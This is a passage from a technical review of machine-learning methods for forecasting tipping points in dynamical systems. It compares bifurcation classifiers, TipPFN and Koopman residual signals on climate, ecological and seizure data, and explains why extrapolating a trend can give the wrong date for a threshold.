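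Even when a method names the bifurcation correctly, an observer may not know whether to expect a jump. Period-doubling, Neimark–Sacker and pitchfork bifurcations each have one form in which the system changes gradually and another in which it jumps, and Bury and colleagues mixed the two forms at random within each class. Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022) address this in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* by training a similar network on both catastrophic and non-catastrophic transitions.

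### Transitions outside the training classes

A classifier of this kind divides a total probability of one among its classes, so it cannot indicate that a record fits none of them. Neither training set includes crises. If the classifier labelled a chaotic record "no bifurcation", an observer could mistake this for a sign of safety. Bury and colleagues say their classifier does not cover global bifurcations or the bifurcations of more complicated attractors, and they suggest forecasting methods such as reservoir computing for systems that range widely over their possible states.

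Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, tested the 2021 classifier on transitions outside its classes and introduced TipPFN, a Transformer trained on simulated saddle-node, Hopf and transcritical bifurcations to estimate how far a system is from its threshold. Besides the record being assessed, TipPFN can take up to three earlier records from the same system, each with a known distance to the threshold. The table gives the area under the receiver-operating curve, where 0.5 is chance.

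| Test | Variance trend | 2021 classifier | TipPFN alone | TipPFN with two earlier records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple saddle-node | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Harvested population | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Atlantic circulation, slow change | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Atlantic circulation, fast change | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Oscillator, fast change | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
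| Epileptic seizures | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

For rate-induced tipping of the Atlantic circulation, the classifier's score of 0.10 is far worse than chance. It usually gave a higher probability of tipping to the runs that did not tip. Short records may be partly to blame, because the classifier is meant for at least 500 readings and the team gave it at most 128, which they stretched or padded. But it did very well on slow change in the same box model with equally short records, so record length alone cannot explain the reversed ranking.

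Giving TipPFN two earlier records raised its score in this test from 0.26 to 0.91. Few observers of a real ocean or lake have such records, because at least some of the records should come from a system that tipped. Sevinchan and colleagues note that some of the extra variables in their simulations responded directly to the changing conditions, which gave TipPFN information that the 2021 classifier did not receive. None of their 12 simulated systems ends in a crisis of a chaotic attractor, so the scores do not measure how any of these methods would perform on one. Every method scored close to chance on seizures, which is consistent with what Wilkat and colleagues found for variance and autocorrelation.

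Training examples of "no transition" matter as much as examples of each type of transition. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, warn that these classifiers remain prone to false alarms on systems unlike their training data, and that training needs a representative set of systems that do not tip. They also question what it means when a classifier gives a tipping probability of 1 well before the event. A lake may never tip if people stop adding nutrients to it next year, and nothing in this year's record can rule that out.

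### Measuring how well a linear rule fits

*Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) uses the Koopman operator, the exact rule for how the expected values of measured quantities change from one step to the next. This rule is linear even if the system is not, and its decay rates are the resonances described earlier. To approximate it, an analyst chooses a set of quantities, such as the last few readings or functions learned by a network, and finds the linear rule that best predicts their next values from their present ones. The warning signal is the residual, the error that remains when only a few patterns of change are kept.

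As a resting state approaches a local bifurcation, the residual should grow because more patterns decay slowly, so a few of them describe the motion less well, and because random disturbances last longer. In this case, the residual is related to variance and autocorrelation.

Recovery need not slow down before rate-induced tipping. Suppose a system's resting state moves by d per step, and half of any deviation from it remains after each step. The system then settles at a distance of 2d behind the resting state. If d rises from 0.1 to 0.4, this lag grows from 0.2 to 0.8, but small disturbances still shrink by half at each step and their autocorrelation stays at 0.5. If the edge of the basin is 1 unit from the resting state, the system is now in danger of tipping, although the usual indicators have not changed.

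Nathaniel and colleagues therefore include a control variable, a record of the changing outside condition, among the measured quantities. They prove that the residual must be large if the resting state moves in a way that the retained patterns do not capture and this movement outweighs the noise. A large residual does not prove that such movement has occurred, since noise or a poor choice of measured quantities can also raise it.

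In simulations of rate-induced tipping, the residual separated tipping from non-tipping runs better than variance and autocorrelation did. The hardest test used ten runs of a global climate model under moderate greenhouse-gas emissions. The Atlantic circulation remained relatively strong in eight runs and became much weaker in two. When the control variable was the flow of sea ice through the Denmark Strait, the residual rose markedly around 2150 in those two runs and stayed comparatively small in the other eight.

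Two weakening runs are a small sample, and an earlier study of the same ten runs had already linked this flow of ice to the weakening. Other control variables gave less informative results. The decay rates were also hard to interpret, because the slowest pattern tended to last longer in the runs that did not tip. Nathaniel and colleagues acknowledge that a rising residual may be difficult to judge without non-tipping runs for comparison. Climate modellers can produce such runs, but none exist for the real Atlantic.

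For a crisis, the method faces the problem that Tantet and colleagues found in the Lorenz equations. A record from the attractor alone gives only the unstable resonances, which did not approach zero. A stable resonance did, but estimating the unstable ones better would not reveal it. Nathaniel and colleagues derive their results for systems near a resting state, so there is no theoretical reason yet to expect the residual to rise before a crisis.

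### Why extrapolation can fail

An analyst who assumes the wrong bifurcation will predict the wrong date, even from a perfectly measured trend. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that when conditions change at a steady rate, the square of the decay rate k falls in a straight line before a saddle-node bifurcation, while k itself falls in a straight line before a Hopf bifurcation. The table shows the threshold an analyst would predict by measuring k at m = 1 and m = 0.25 and extending a straight line. The true threshold is at m = 0 in every case.

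| What is approaching | Line through k reaches zero at | Line through k² reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|
| Saddle-node, k = 2√m | m = −0.5 | m = 0 |
| Hopf, k = m | m = 0 | m = 0.2 |
| Sharp kink, k = 2 | Never | Never |

Naming the bifurcation correctly would therefore improve a forecast of its timing. In *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025) instead train a network to predict directly where the tipping point lies, even from unevenly spaced readings. In the comparison by Sevinchan and colleagues, this method averaged 0.44, slightly worse than chance, even though it was also given the changing parameter as an input.

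Du Plessis and colleagues describe other ways extrapolation fails. The change in outside conditions may speed up or reverse, a different pattern may become the slowest to recover, and a trend may indicate a small transition but not a larger one beyond it. They recommend forecasting whether a system will tip within a fixed period, because nobody can test a prediction with no time limit.

Some failures are unavoidable without outside knowledge. For example, a second version of the logistic map might cap values at 0.98, perhaps because of a shortage of space. The original map never exceeds 0.975 for r up to 3.9, so both versions produce identical records in that range. At r = 4.01, paths escape in the original map but not in the capped one. A network trained at r = 3.7, 3.8 and 3.9 must give the same forecast for both, so at least one forecast will be wrong. More data from the same range of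 r would not help.

Knowledge of the system can supply information that the training record lacks. Patel and Ott showed this with a noisy version of the Lorenz equations, in which the system leaves a resting state at a subcritical Hopf bifurcation and jumps to a distant chaotic attractor. A reservoir computer trained on data from before the jump correctly predicted that the resting state would become unstable, but its predicted trajectory then grew to impossibly large values because the data contained no information about the distant attractor.

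Patel and Ott then combined the reservoir with a second set of Lorenz equations in which two of the three coefficients were twice their true values. These equations made poor forecasts alone, but the combination predicted both the jump and the chaos after it, with some error in the timing. Fewer than 1% of its runs failed to tip. However, the inaccurate equations still had the right mathematical form, and ecologists often disagree about which form is right for a lake or a fish stock.
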